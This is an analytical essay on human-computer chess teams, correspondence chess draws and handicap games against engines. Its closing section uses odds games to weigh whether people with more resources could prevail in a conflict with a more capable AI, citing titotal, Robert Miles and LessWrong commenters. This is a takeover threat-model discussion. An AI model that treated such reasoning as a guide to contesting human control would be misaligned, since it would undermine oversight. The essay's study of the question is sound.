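Freestyle chess lets players consult engines, books, friends or grandmasters during a game. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi and the German magazine *Computer-Schach und Spiele* sponsored eight online freestyle tournaments, usually called the PAL/CSS tournaments, between 2005 and 2008. Each side had at least 60 minutes per game plus 15 seconds a move. Entrants could also let an engine make every decision, so human-computer teams, known as centaurs, played engines under the same rules.

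### The 2005 tournament

The first tournament began in May 2005 with a qualifier for 48 entrants from 20 countries. About ten advanced to the main event, where they joined grandmasters, international masters and prominent computer teams in a field of 43.

Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was the favourite. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that Hydra's developers entered two versions. The 16-processor version played without human help and scored 3½ points out of 8. The 32-processor version had an operator who could intervene, and scored 4. Neither reached the quarter-finals. The Hydra team said they had installed the larger version only two days before the event and had not fully tested it.

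An unknown entry called ZackS won the qualifier with 6 points out of 7 and the main event with 6½ out of 8. According to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005), six of the other seven quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers. The seventh, Dieb Fritz, was a fast server playing without a human. It lost to the grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev, who had a weaker machine.

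ZackS then won the final 2½–1½ against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who was working with computers and another strong player. Some spectators suspected that Kasparov was secretly choosing ZackS's moves. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified the winners as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with US ratings of 1685 and just under 1400. They had three ordinary computers and no help from titled players.

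### Kasparov's claim about process

Kasparov drew a general lesson from this result in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), an essay for the New York Review of Books. He argued that a weak player with a machine and a good process was better than a strong computer alone and, which he found more remarkable, better than a strong player with a machine and a worse process (quoted by the blog Teeming Multitudes, 2010).

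The tournament is good evidence that ZackS was a strong team. Its 12½ points from 15 games in the first two stages correspond to a performance about 280 rating points above its average opponent. The final is much weaker evidence, because ZackS won one game and drew three. The team also came close to elimination in the quarter-finals, where Cramton thought one of its positions was probably lost.

It is less clear that process was the reason. Stephen had played more than 10,000 engine games on the Playchess server, so the "weak" player was an expert at using engines, a skill that ordinary chess ratings don't measure. The team also had prepared openings and three computers. Kasparov's "process" covers all of these, and one tournament isn't enough to tell which of them mattered.

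Kasparov also chose his example after seeing who had won. Other amateurs with engines did badly. Konstantin Orfenov, who had never faced a grandmaster or international master, scored 3 out of 8 in the main event. The six titled quarter-finalists aren't conclusive evidence either, because titled players and prominent computer teams made up about three-quarters of the main field.

Later tournaments support the narrower claim that skill with engines mattered more than a chess title. ChessBase noted that Cramton reached the final of the eighth tournament under another name. Vasik Rajlich, an international master who wrote the engine Rybka, led the winning team in the third and sixth tournaments. Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who directed a later event, wrote that chess masters had not done especially well in these years because many knew too little about computers.

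Kasparov's remark that Hydra was no match for a strong player with a weak laptop is less well supported. ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* reports that a team using Hydra won the next event. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that a 32-processor machine called Mission Control, playing by itself, finished first of 112 entrants in the sixth tournament's qualifier in 2007. Mission Control came sixth in the ten-player final, which Rajlich's team won.

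### What a person did during the game

Teams did much of their work before the game. Engines usually take their first moves from an opening book, a file of stored moves, and often repeat the same moves. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* describes how, in 2014, Alcala saw an automatic engine lose with the French Defence and prepared a line against it for his own game. Preparation also helped against people. In the decisive game of the 2005 final, ZackS chose a variation that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games. After 15 moves, the team had more time on its clock than at the start, because each move added 15 seconds.

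Once the preparation ran out, a person could decide how to divide the computers' time. An engine might spend minutes on an obvious recapture, or too little time on the move that decided the game. In *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*, Stephen and Cramton (2005) say they usually chose up to three candidate moves and each analysed different ones. When one of them found a promising line, they went through it together and compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder and Fritz.

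Comparing engines helped because they had different weaknesses. If two engines disagree about a position, at least one is wrong, so the position is worth more time. The person also needs some idea of which engine to trust. Stephen and Cramton knew how each of their engines tended to evaluate certain types of position, and they sometimes rejected the move that nearly all the engines ranked first.

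A person can also guide an engine deeper into a line than it would search by itself. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) describes a game between two centaurs in which Black could have won with a queen check. The win depended on a rook sacrifice whose benefit came only about ten moves later. Houdini, a leading engine of the time, needed 80 minutes on a four-core computer to rank the check first. But when someone entered the check and the next few moves by hand, Stockfish found the probable win in about half a minute. The player with Black missed the win because he trusted engines that rated the check as a draw.

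Finally, people helped by steering towards positions that the opposing engine misjudged. Kosyrev's win against Dieb Fritz seems to be an example. The machine fixed its central pawns on dark squares, where they blocked its own dark-squared bishop. Kosyrev exchanged pieces until, more than 20 moves later, that bishop was a serious weakness. The commentator Dieter Steinwender thought that only a person could have planned so far ahead, though the result doesn't prove that Kosyrev planned it.

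### Regan's study of the moves

*Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) compared the quality of the moves instead of the results. It covered 129 games from three PAL/CSS finals and 84 games between seven of the strongest engines of the same period. The engine Rybka 3 evaluated all the reasonable moves in each position, and a statistical model used these evaluations to predict how a player of any given rating would choose. The model could therefore be used to find the rating that best fitted the moves actually played.

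| Games | Rating from all moves | Rating from the first 60 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Teams, 2007–08 | 3106 | 3112 |
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 2985 | 3056 |
| Engines alone, 2013 | 3083 | 3096 |

The teams were rated 121 points above the engines of their time. But the engines' games were much longer, and the late moves lowered the engines' rating. Without the moves after move 60, the teams' lead is 56 points, equivalent to an expected score of 58 percent for the teams. This lead is about 2.6 standard errors, based on the uncertainty ranges that Regan and colleagues give, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

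Some of the teams' lead may also have come from hardware, because a team could use several computers while each engine ran on a single processor core, though with more time per game. The team sample also includes the final in which Mission Control played.

The method also relies on an engine, Rybka 3, to evaluate the moves. If a team analyzes a position more deeply than Rybka 3, the method can count the team's best moves as mistakes. It could also overrate teams, because many had used earlier versions of Rybka, which might have led them to the moves Rybka 3 rates highest.

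In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Regan dealt with the second problem by using Stockfish 4, from 2013, as the judge. He compared 850 performances from all eight PAL/CSS tournaments with 849 by engines from the same years. Teams had 85 of the 100 highest rates of agreement with Stockfish's first choice, but they did slightly worse than the engines when he ranked the performances by average error.

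The teams' agreement with Rybka was high partly because their games contained more positions in which one move was clearly best, and such moves are easier to match. Regan and colleagues' model predicts that a player rated 3050 would agree with Rybka on 65 percent of moves in the team games and 59.5 percent in the engine games. Their rating method adjusts for this difference, but a simple count of matching moves doesn't. The evidence that the teams played better is therefore real but depends on the measure, and the 56-point estimate is more believable than the teams' hold on nearly all the top places in the agreement list.

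### When the advantage disappeared

Regan and colleagues wrote that the teams' lead over engines had disappeared by 2014, because the engines of 2013 played about as well as the teams of 2007–08. But this comparison can't show when the lead ended, since a team in 2013 would also have used the newer engines and might still have played better than the engines alone.

In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (November 2013), the economist Tyler Cowen suggested that the turning point was near. He cited a forum discussion in which some players thought that people no longer helped in 90-minute games but still did with a day per move, as in correspondence chess. Cowen expected most kinds of human help to become less useful as engines improved, and thought a person could help for years and then quite suddenly add nothing. He expected engines to keep disagreeing, but people would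 have to search deeper to find the disagreements and would find it harder to know which engine was right.

The first large test, the Freestyle Battle 2014, came three months later. In this online tournament, 30 entrants all played each other, with 90 minutes per game plus 15 seconds a move. Anson Williams and his helpers won with 20½ points out of 29, a point ahead of Alcala, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). A win by a human-computer team was to be expected, because 25 of the 30 entrants played all or most of their games as such teams.

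The games between centaurs and engines are more useful. After 18 of the 29 rounds, Nickel counted 96 of them. The centaurs had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13, a score of 56 percent. They had also had White more often, and they owed their lead entirely to those games:

| Centaurs' colour | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| Black | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |

If both colours count equally, the centaurs' score falls to about 54 percent, a lead of around 30 rating points. The standard error is about three percentage points, so the true advantage could have been zero. Nickel concluded that the centaurs' advantage came mainly from the opening and almost vanished when they gained nothing there. The centaurs won four games, drew 22 and lost four against a private engine on especially powerful hardware. In a preliminary analysis of the tournament, Regan and colleagues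 also found no sign that the teams played better overall than engines alone.

By 2017, human-computer teams no longer had a measurable lead over engines. Juan Molina, a regular competitor who posts as Ozymandias, calculated performance ratings for the Ultimate Challenge, a tournament with $20,000 in prizes. His list in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* has an engine called Zor at 2600 and the three best regular centaurs between 2587 and 2589. The gap is too small to show that Zor was better, because it had won three games and drawn 17, and one more draw in place of a win would have lowered its rating by about 18 points.

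Some of those involved disagreed about what this meant. Patrik Schoupal, one of those three centaurs, wrote in the forum thread *$20,000 ICUC* that a person could no longer suggest anything the engines hadn't already found. Ozymandias still thought that a centaur played better than an engine, but by so little that the choice had become a matter of style. In an interview published by chess24 (2017), Kasparov said he still believed that a good operator with several programs was better than the strongest program alone, but he gave no recent results to support this.

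In games of an hour or two per side, good teams probably had a real advantage over engines until at least 2008. That advantage was small or absent by early 2014, and no later result shows that it came back. The decline can't be dated more exactly because nobody held a comparable tournament between 2008 and 2014.

### Whether people made the engines worse

If a team no longer beats an engine, the person may be adding nothing or making the team's results worse. In 2014 people certainly made the results worse in some games. Molina (2014), in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, lists five games from the Freestyle Battle in which an error clearly changed the result. The errors were two mouse slips, a wrongly entered move, a blunder in a drawn endgame and an engine bug. In another game, a player short of time resigned a playable position because he thought he had blundered.

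People also slow their teams down. An engine playing alone keeps calculating while its opponent thinks, and it doesn't lose time reading screens or entering moves. Nickel lists these as reasons centaurs lost, along with people interrupting an engine before it found the key move.

Two matches in California in 2014 show how hard it is for even a grandmaster to know when to overrule an engine. In July Daniel Naroditsky played four games against Stockfish 5 with help from Rybka 3, a 2008 engine rated about 240 points lower. Stockfish had no opening book. *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* (Naroditsky, 2014) describes how he followed Rybka's first choice into a lost position in the opening game. In the second he rightly rejected one of its suggestions. Later, tired after a long defence, he quickly played a move that Rybka had briefly rated best, and it ruined a position he could probably have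 drawn. He thought he would never have played it if he had considered the position himself.

Nakamura played his two games against Stockfish with Rybka's help in August. Klein reports in *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"* that Rybka ran on a 2008 laptop, while Stockfish ran on an eight-core desktop without an opening book or endgame tables. In the game he lost, Nakamura had a closed position that seemed safe. On move 115 he advanced a pawn because Rybka's analysis suggested that White was about to make progress. The advance left holes around his king, and he resigned 32 moves later.

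With Rybka's help, Naroditsky scored half a point in four games and Nakamura half a point in two. Rybka alone would be expected to score about 1.3 points in six games, based on the engines' ratings. Those ratings don't account for the slow laptop, so the grandmasters may have added something, but not enough to make either match close.

The 2017 tournament allows a more direct comparison, because entrants could switch between playing as a centaur and letting an engine play. On Molina's list, nine entrants had at least four games of each kind. Four performed better as centaurs and five with the engine alone, and the average difference was less than one rating point. Each entrant's sample is tiny, but the results show no sign that human judgement systematically weakened the engines.

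However, Molina had corrected the results for mouse slips and disconnections, so his list leaves out one of the main ways people hurt their results. About 89 percent of the games were draws, so a single slip could decide a prize. Thomas Zipproth, who competed with an engine and his own opening book, warned in the same forum discussion that without such corrections, these accidents would matter more than the engines' play.

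## What a person can still add to a stronger engine

By 2017, human-computer teams no longer did measurably better than engines alone, but that doesn't prove that people had no useful ideas left. A weaker partner can improve a stronger one's results if it is right in some positions where the stronger one is wrong, and if someone recognises enough of those positions.

Suppose an engine finds the right move in 90 of 100 difficult positions and a person finds it in 70:

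| Who is right | Positions |
|---|---|
| Both | 66 |
| Only the engine | 24 |
| Only the person | 4 |
| Neither | 6 |

If the team always chooses the better move, it gets 94 positions right, four more than the engine alone. If it tosses a coin whenever the two disagree, it gets 80 on average. The engine is right in 24 of the 28 positions where exactly one partner is right, or 86 percent. Anyone choosing between the two moves has to pick the right one more often than that to improve on the engine. For example, if the person overrules the engine in five of these positions and is right in three, the team's total rises to 91. If the person is right in two, it falls to 89.

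Both conditions become harder to meet as the engine improves. If a new engine gets 98 out of 100 positions right, the person can correct at most two, and has to find them among the 98 where overruling the engine would be a mistake.

### A simulated team

In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) studied this problem with programs in place of people. The human side of the team was the version of Maia that imitates players rated 1900. The engine side was a Leela network that had learned only from games against itself. Neither partner used search. The team played any move both partners preferred, and when they disagreed, a third program, called the manager, chose between their moves.

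In the first experiment, the partners were about equally strong and played against Stockfish with a very shallow search. Each version of the team played 1,000 games, one with each colour from each of 500 opening positions. The last column below uses the Elo formula to convert the scores into rating differences.

| Who chose the moves | Score | Elo gain over Maia alone |
|---|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35% | – |
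| Maia alone | 40% | – |
| Stockfish 14 as manager, shallowest search | 48% | 55 |
| Stockfish 14 as manager, best result with deeper search | 50% | 70 |
| Trained manager | 54% | 100 |
| Oracle | 80% | 310 |

A random choice between the partners' moves scored between Leela's result and Maia's, so variety alone didn't help.

The trained manager started with no knowledge of chess. The researchers recorded the positions in which Maia and Leela disagreed, then played each one out with Maia's move and with Leela's. The current manager made all the later choices in both versions. The researchers then used the results to train the next manager on which partner's move had worked better. Its input was only the position, not the two moves, so it had to learn which partner to choose in each kind of position.

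Stockfish was a less successful manager, although at its deepest setting it would have scored 94 percent playing its own moves. According to Shoresh and Loewenstein, it did worse because it evaluates each move as if it will play the rest of the game itself, so it can choose a move that works only with a precise follow-up that neither partner will find. Deeper search weakened Leela's odds bots for a similar reason.

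The oracle played out both moves against an exact copy of the opponent and chose the one with the better result. Shoresh and Loewenstein take its 80 percent score as a sign of how much the partners could gain from each other. But part of that score comes from knowing how the opponent will reply. A real team doesn't have this information, and it would help any team choosing between two moves.

In three further experiments, the researchers paired the same Maia with increasingly strong Leela networks, and strengthened the opponent so that Leela alone always scored about 50 percent. At the smallest difference in strength, both managers still improved on Leela's score, though the trained manager now gained less than Stockfish did. At the two larger differences, neither manager improved on Leela's score, but the oracle still did, choosing Maia's move only occasionally. Maia could therefore still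 help in a few important positions, but the managers couldn't identify them.

The experiment offers little support for a simple rule about when a person should overrule the engine. In the team of equals, the trained manager tended to choose Maia later in the game and when the opponent had less material, but no single feature of the position had more than a small effect. A manager that could only add up such features with fixed weights learned to choose the same partner every time. The trained manager seemed to have learned some chess, since it gave more weight to pieces under attack. Shoresh and Loewenstein conclude that a person who knew no chess would probably add nothing to a team.

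No people took part in these experiments, and Maia is a limited substitute. It matches the human move only about half the time, and it can't compare several engines or guide one deeper into a promising line, as people did in freestyle tournaments. Leela was weaker than Maia in the first experiment and never used search. The 100-point gain therefore can't be applied to a grandmaster working with Stockfish. It is more relevant that the gain disappeared as the engine got stronger, because a modern engine is far stronger than its human partner.

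Groups of people also find it difficult to recognise a good idea. Shoresh and Loewenstein cite an experiment in which teams failed to solve analytical problems that one of their members had solved. The answers were hard to check, and the other members voted them down.

### A few moves of engine help

A person can also make most of the decisions and get help from an engine only occasionally. To understand cheating, Keren (2026) measured the value of such help in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* Two copies of Stockfish set to a rating of 1500 played each other. A third copy, set to the maximum rating of 3190, could choose a few of White's moves. The scores below are White's averages over a million games.

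| Moves chosen by the helper | At random times | When the immediate gain is large | When waiting is unlikely to be better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 66% | 71% |
| 2 | 53% | 76% | 82% |
| 3 | 55% | 84% | – |
| 4 | 57% | 91% | – |
| 5 | 59% | – | – |

Without help, White scored 51 to 52 percent. Help on one move at the best time was worth about 140 Elo points, and help on two was worth about 255. Help on five moves at random times was worth only about 50.

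The first timing rule compares the helper's move with the moves White is likely to play. If the helper has one move to give, it steps in when its move would raise White's expected score by at least 20.5 percentage points. The second rule also estimates how much the helper could gain by waiting.

Under both rules, the helper analyses every position in the game, even if it chooses only one move. A person who could ask an engine for a single move would have to notice the critical moment without help. That is hard, because people often make their worst mistakes in positions that seem safe. The benefit would probably fall between the random result and the well-timed one.

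People would also gain less because they are worse at winning from good positions. Keren looked at Lichess games between players rated about 1500 in which White had an expected score of 75 percent at move 30. White scored only 64 percent in these games, compared with 81 percent in the engine games. Across all the positions compared, people scored about 8 percentage points lower than engines. Keren therefore cautiously estimates that a person who gets one well-timed move would score 63 percent, which is still a gain of about 80 Elo points.

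These players were equally strong, so we can't infer from the results how many moves of help a person would need against a superhuman engine. On equal terms the person would probably need many, because they would keep making small mistakes between consultations. But a few could help a lot if the person also had extra material. In the earlier example, a player who is ahead and has a 2 percent chance of a decisive error on each move has a 24 percent chance of getting through 70 moves without making one. If a helper prevents the first error, the chance of keeping the win rises to 59 percent. If it prevents the first two, the chance rises to 83 percent.

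### Correspondence chess

The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets players consult engines and databases as much as they like and spend days or weeks on a move. Its world championship finals take years, and almost every game is now a draw.

| World championship final | Games | Ordinary wins |
|---|---|---|
| 32nd, 2020–22 | 136 | 1 |
| 33rd, 2022–25 | 136 | 0 |
| 34th, from December 2024 | 105, with 54% finished by August 2026 | 0 so far |

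Jon Edwards of the United States won the 32nd final with two wins and 14 draws. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), he won one game after his opponent apparently entered the wrong move, and the other against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. The other 120 games in the final included only one ordinary win.

The 33rd final had ten joint champions. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) lists 126 draws and 10 wins. All 10 wins resulted from the death of one player, the former champion A. S. Dronov. The following year's report (Tani, 2026) lists every finished game in the 34th final as a draw. Some of the unfinished games may still produce a winner.

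Fewer correspondence games used to end in draws. Marjan Šemrl won the 24th World Championship with six wins in 16 games (ICCF, *World Championship 24 Final*). By 2015 the draw rate had already risen enough that Nickel (2015) proposed a new scoring system in *Correspondence Chess*.

Draws are less common among weaker players. In the forum thread *correspondence chess in the age of NNUE* (2021), Ozymandias, a regular freestyle competitor, gave figures for more than 140,000 recent games. (NNUE is the type of small, fast network Stockfish uses.) The draw rate was close to 60 percent after he removed the weakest players, and above 95 percent in the 14,000 or so games between the strongest. Part of the difference is probably due to engine use, since Ozymandias thought many of the weaker players used engines little or not at all.

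### What the players say they contribute

Edwards (2023), in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, says that he came up with the new opening moves and long plans himself and used computers to check them. He admits to having very powerful machines but denies that they simply outplayed the others.

Edwards's article *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* describes his examples in more detail. In one game, a published opening book recommended castling, which led to an endgame a pawn ahead. Engines rated this endgame highly, but it was a draw. Edwards found a rook move that led to a different endgame, which he won. In a 2017 game against the Russian correspondence champion Evgeny Lobanov, he prepared a bishop move that seemed to lose a piece. Its strength became clear only several moves later, and he won that game too.

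Edwards played both games before neural networks had greatly improved the engines. His main example from the 32nd final is a draw with Sergey Osipov. The pawns were mostly fixed, and Edwards manoeuvred for 37 moves until Osipov advanced one pawn one square. Edwards believed he could force it further, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He tried another plan, but it didn't win.

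In an interview with Carter (2023), Edwards called computers "miserable planners" and said people were far better at long-term planning in such positions. The Osipov game is weak evidence for this because the plan didn't win, so an engine evaluation that gave it no value may have been correct. Edwards's two wins in the final don't support the claim either, since they came from a clerical error and a forfeit. He is more cautious in his own article, where he says long manoeuvres in fixed positions may be people's main remaining hope.

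People also help by preparing the tools. On the podcast Back in America, Edwards describes training his own neural networks on top correspondence games. One contributor to the 2021 thread had looked for positions that neural networks evaluated better than traditional engines did, but expected to find fewer such positions as engines incorporated neural networks.

Stephen Ham, who described himself in that thread as the top-rated American correspondence grandmaster, thought that human input was "99% eliminated" at the highest level, apart from the choice of openings. He still thought the engines were imperfect, because he had seen their evaluations change completely after long searches. *Is chess a draw?* (2026), a blog post by a player with an ICCF rating of 2518, is more positive about human input and argues that finding the draw is the real skill.

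### Two explanations for the draws

The simplest explanation for all these draws is that people add nothing, so each game is between two very similar engines. The other explanation is that any contribution people make doesn't show in the results, because even perfect play probably can't beat an opponent who avoids every losing mistake.

Computer hardware provides some evidence for the second explanation. While the 33rd final was still being played, Uski (2023) noted in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* that all 55 finished games were draws, even though one finalist, Tansel Turgut, seemed to have an exceptionally powerful computer. Turgut ended as one of the ten joint champions, and his only win was against Dronov. More computing power makes engines stronger, so if it doesn't visibly affect the results, a modest human contribution could be invisible too.

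The draws would be hard to interpret even in a game with more room for skill, because both sides have a person. If everyone contributed equally, their contributions would cancel out. Measuring what people add would require some entrants to let an engine play alone on similar hardware, as in the freestyle tournaments.

The second explanation can therefore account for nearly all the draws, whether or not the first is true. Ham's account and the later freestyle results are better reasons than the draws to think that the human contribution is small. Ratings can't settle the matter, because only one of the about 300 games that ended normally in the three finals had a winner. A player who won one game in 300 and drew the rest would be only about one Elo point ahead of the opposition.

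Organisers have started to test formats that might reveal smaller differences between players. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) puts the draw rate in many correspondence events at around 98 percent and announces a 78-game tournament with a finer scoring system. A win counts 5–0, and a draw counts 3–1 in favour of the side with more material at the end, or 2–2 if material is equal. The system would separate more players, but it would also change their goal, because it rewards extra material that is sometimes useless in normal chess.

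Another approach is to start from unequal conditions. In 2022 a correspondence server held a trial in which Black couldn't castle on the kingside but received the full point for a draw. Nigel Robson, who took part, wrote in Kaan's thread *The 100 pct draw problem in ICCF (top) correspondence chess* that the results seemed likely to reflect the players' relative strength, though few games had finished. In August 2025, Bokar announced in *ICCF* an unrated trial with unbalanced openings from the organisers of a major engine championship. Harvey Williamson, who was playing in an event of this kind, suggested in Uski's thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025) that 99 percent of the games would not be draws.

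If a player repeatedly won with White and drew with Black from the same openings, that would be a better sign of a human contribution than more wins alone. If the player also did better than an engine running alone on the same hardware, that would be good evidence that the person was adding something. More wins wouldn't necessarily mean that people were contributing more, because they can come from the opening. If an opening is so bad for Black that White always wins, two players who each take White once will finish level.

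## What the game results imply about lasting machine superiority

Some people treat handicap games as evidence about a conflict between people and an AI system more capable than they are. The optimistic argument has four premises:

1. With enough extra resources, a weaker player can beat a stronger one.
2. The amount needed is modest.
3. The amount stays modest as machines improve.
4. Real conflicts resemble board games in the ways that matter.

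If all four are true, people with more resources could hold their own against a smarter AI.

titotal made a version of this argument after playing Stockfish at odds. It was a reply to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared a fight against an advanced AI to an amateur's game against a grandmaster, and thought the details hardly mattered because nobody can expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal answered that an amateur can do it with an extra queen. If people caught a dangerous AI early, it might be far cleverer than they are but still depend on them for electricity and computers, while they had the world's armies.

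titotal's conclusion was cautious. The games show that victory for the smarter side isn't a foregone conclusion, but they don't show how large an advantage people would need. titotal guessed that people would need a much larger numerical advantage than the 30 percent that queen odds provide, because outnumbered generals have won many battles.

The opposing argument is that a small lead in ability outweighs almost any difference in resources. Several readers defended it when titotal's post appeared on LessWrong, a forum with many discussions of AI risk. One expected a very modest advantage in intelligence to be enough to win from almost any starting position, because people are slow and the world is complicated. Another compared people in the "game" of real life to a four-year-old playing their third game of chess.

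### Can extra resources beat better play?

Even a near-beginner can beat a superhuman chess engine if the handicap is large enough, because an engine left with only its king can't give checkmate. A reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played only about 15 normal games in their life beat Leela within about nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. Miles's general rule therefore fails as stated.

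Extra resources help only a player who knows how to use them. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimated the rating gap that a knight offsets in casual games. When he was rated about 2400, he broke even giving a knight to students rated about 1800, a gap of 600 points. He thought an 1800 player could give a knight to a 1400, a 1400 to an 1100, and an 1100 to a 900. The gap shrinks from 600 points to 200 because weaker players soon lose a piece anyway.

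The two sides disagree mainly about whether people are more like the four-year-old or a competent amateur. More money, soldiers or computers could be decisive if people are like the amateur, but will help them little against a skilled opponent if they are like the child. titotal's games can't settle the question, because titotal understood chess well enough to know that exchanging pieces would help.

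Readers also looked for evidence outside board games. One pointed out that strategy video games often give the computer extra resources at higher difficulty levels, and good players still win. This supports the opposing argument, but only for computer players that use their resources badly. On LessWrong, another reader noted that the Chinese government had far more money than OpenAI but had not built a better language model. Someone replied that China had not spent all its money on language models, so the example didn't compare skill with resources in use.

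### Is the amount modest?

The table converts some of Kaufman's break-even estimates into the percentage of extra material the person has, using the traditional piece values.

| Person's rating | Person's time | Break-even handicap | Extra material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2600 | 90'+30" | Knight | 8% |
| 2400 | 90'+30" | Rook | 15% |
| 2000 | 90'+30" | Two knights | 18% |
| Slightly below 2400 | Blitz | Queen | 30% |

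A grandmaster with plenty of time needs a modest advantage. In Go, Shin's lead of 18.5 points was about 5 percent of the 361 points on the board. Weaker players need more, as do strong players with little time. A player rated slightly below 2400 is still better than almost everyone who plays chess, so an average person would need far more than an extra queen in a blitz game against the same engine.

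titotal's own estimate didn't last, because Leela's queen-odds bots turned out to be much stronger at that handicap than Stockfish. One LessWrong reader later wrote that this severely undermined the post's main result. Another had defended the experiment on the grounds that it could have gone the other way: if Stockfish had kept winning despite an overwhelming disadvantage, this reader would have become more worried. By that standard, Leela's later wins are a reason for more concern. Gillen, who collected the data on Leela's games, makes a similar point in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*. Many people feel sure that structural advantages beat intelligence, and playing Leela is a good way to complicate that belief.

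None of these percentages applies directly to a real conflict. An extra knight is only 8 percent more material but is enough to win with correct play, while an army 8 percent larger than its opponent is not guaranteed to win.

### Does it stay modest as machines improve?

To see whether the machine's lead is growing, we need results at the same handicap and a similar time control, against players of similar strength. Few pairs of results come close:

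| Handicap and time | Earlier result | Later result | Engine's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, classical | About 2015: even with players rated 2100 | 2025: even with players rated 2600 | 500 points |
| Knight, 3'+2" | About 2015: even with ordinary grandmasters | 2025: 96% against top-50 players | About 750 points |
| Knight, 15'+10" | 2020: 17% against Smerdon | 2024: 85% against Lenderman | About 590 points |
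| Two stones, fast games | January 2018: 88% against professionals | 2026: about 90% against professionals | None visible |

The 2015 figures are Kaufman's recollections, which a reader quoted in the comments on titotal's post. The 750-point gain also assumes ratings of about 2500 for an ordinary grandmaster and 2700 for a top-50 player. All the chess comparisons point to a large gain, but none is precise.

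The comparison between Smerdon and Lenderman is the most direct, because both were rated around 2500 when they played and had the same time control. Lenderman's earlier matches show the same trend. He was rated 2623 when he played Komodo in 2015, according to *Komodo Rocks Lenderman, Nakamura Match Slated For Jan*. *Man vs. Machine*, a preview of his 2020 match, reports that he lost two rapid matches to Komodo at handicaps smaller than a knight. After Smerdon's win, the Komodo team planned eight games in which Lenderman would give up a pawn in return for the knight. Kaufman still thought Komodo was probably the underdog. Four years later, with a full extra knight, Lenderman scored only about 15 percent against Leela. His rating had fallen by more than 100 points by then, so his decline accounts for part of that change.

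Most of the engines' gain seems to come from better preparation for handicap games rather than from better chess in general. Leela gained about 430 points at knight odds in the nine months when it acquired an odds network, and about 150 more online from search contempt. By comparison, the last two Stockfish versions each gained at most about 45 points in normal chess. As a rough guide to what ordinary progress contributed, Komodo's successor, Dragon, did about 160 points better than Komodo at knight odds before anyone had trained an odds network.

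Engines in 2020 could have given larger handicaps if someone had trained them to, so Smerdon's win showed the limits of one program's preparation more than the limits of machines. The rapid gains since then may slow once developers have used up the easy improvements. Kaufman wrote in March 2025 that there had to be limits, but that the Leela bots kept passing the ones he and others had expected. According to Leela Chess Zero's report on the Jerusalem event, two years earlier nobody on the project would have imagined beating grandmasters by wide margins in rapid games at rook odds.

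In Go, by contrast, the machine's lead over professionals has hardly changed in eight years, judged by two-stone games. According to the International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P*, FineArt won 30 of 34 games against professionals at two stones in January 2018. One win, in 77 moves, was against Ke Jie, then among the best players in the world, who said FineArt was as strong as he was even after giving him two stones. In 2026 Morse put FineArt's win rate in such games at about 90 percent, and Shin won two of three long games against KataGo at two stones.

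A match in December 2019 fits this pattern. American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol drops to AI player in final career match* (2020) reports that Lee won the first of three games against the Korean engine HanDol with two stones, lost the second without a handicap, and lost the third. In the forum thread *Lee Sedol v HanDol* (2019), contributors explain that White kept the normal 7.5 points of komi in the third game. If White also kept it in the first, Lee split the two handicap games with a starting lead of only about 11 or 12 points. He said afterwards that HanDol wasn't really strong at handicap Go, and that some of his younger colleagues could probably have won the third game.

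There are at least three possible reasons why the handicap in Go has stayed about the same. Engines may already be close to perfect play, as Morse believes, which would leave little room for improvement. Professionals may have improved at about the same rate as engines by studying with them. Or Go engines may be where chess engines were in 2020, because nobody has yet trained one for handicap games against people as thoroughly as the Leela team has in chess. A match with KataGo's handicap mode turned on would begin to test the third explanation.

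Separating human improvement from engine improvement would require a fixed opponent. Old KataGo networks are still available, so organisers could have today's professionals play a network from 2020 and compare their scores with those from games played at that time. Part of any improvement would be knowledge of engines rather than of Go. Shin, for example, had memorised KataGo's answers to the long corner sequence he played in his second game.

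### Three meanings of a lasting lead

The claim that machines will stay ahead may refer to play on equal terms, play at a fixed handicap, or play against an opponent who has found a flaw in the machine, and the evidence is different for each.

The engines' lead in even games looks permanent. It wasn't yet complete in 2017. Computer-go.info lists AlphaGo's 3–0 win over Ke Jie that May, but in June another engine, DeepZen, split two even games against professionals. By 2026, as Son reported, even Shin considered an even game hopeless. Engines can keep this lead without improving, because a program that is good enough today will play equally well in 20 years.

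The side that is ahead at a fixed handicap can change over time. With an extra knight in 15-minute games, grandmasters were ahead in 2020 and behind by 2024. With two stones in a long Go game, the best player in the world is roughly level with KataGo. With an extra rook in a classical game, the top players are probably still ahead. The Leela team expects to overtake them, but Blass thinks most chess players believe that no engine will ever overtake the top players in classical games, even at knight odds. The optimistic argument assumes unequal resources, so it depends on this kind of lead.

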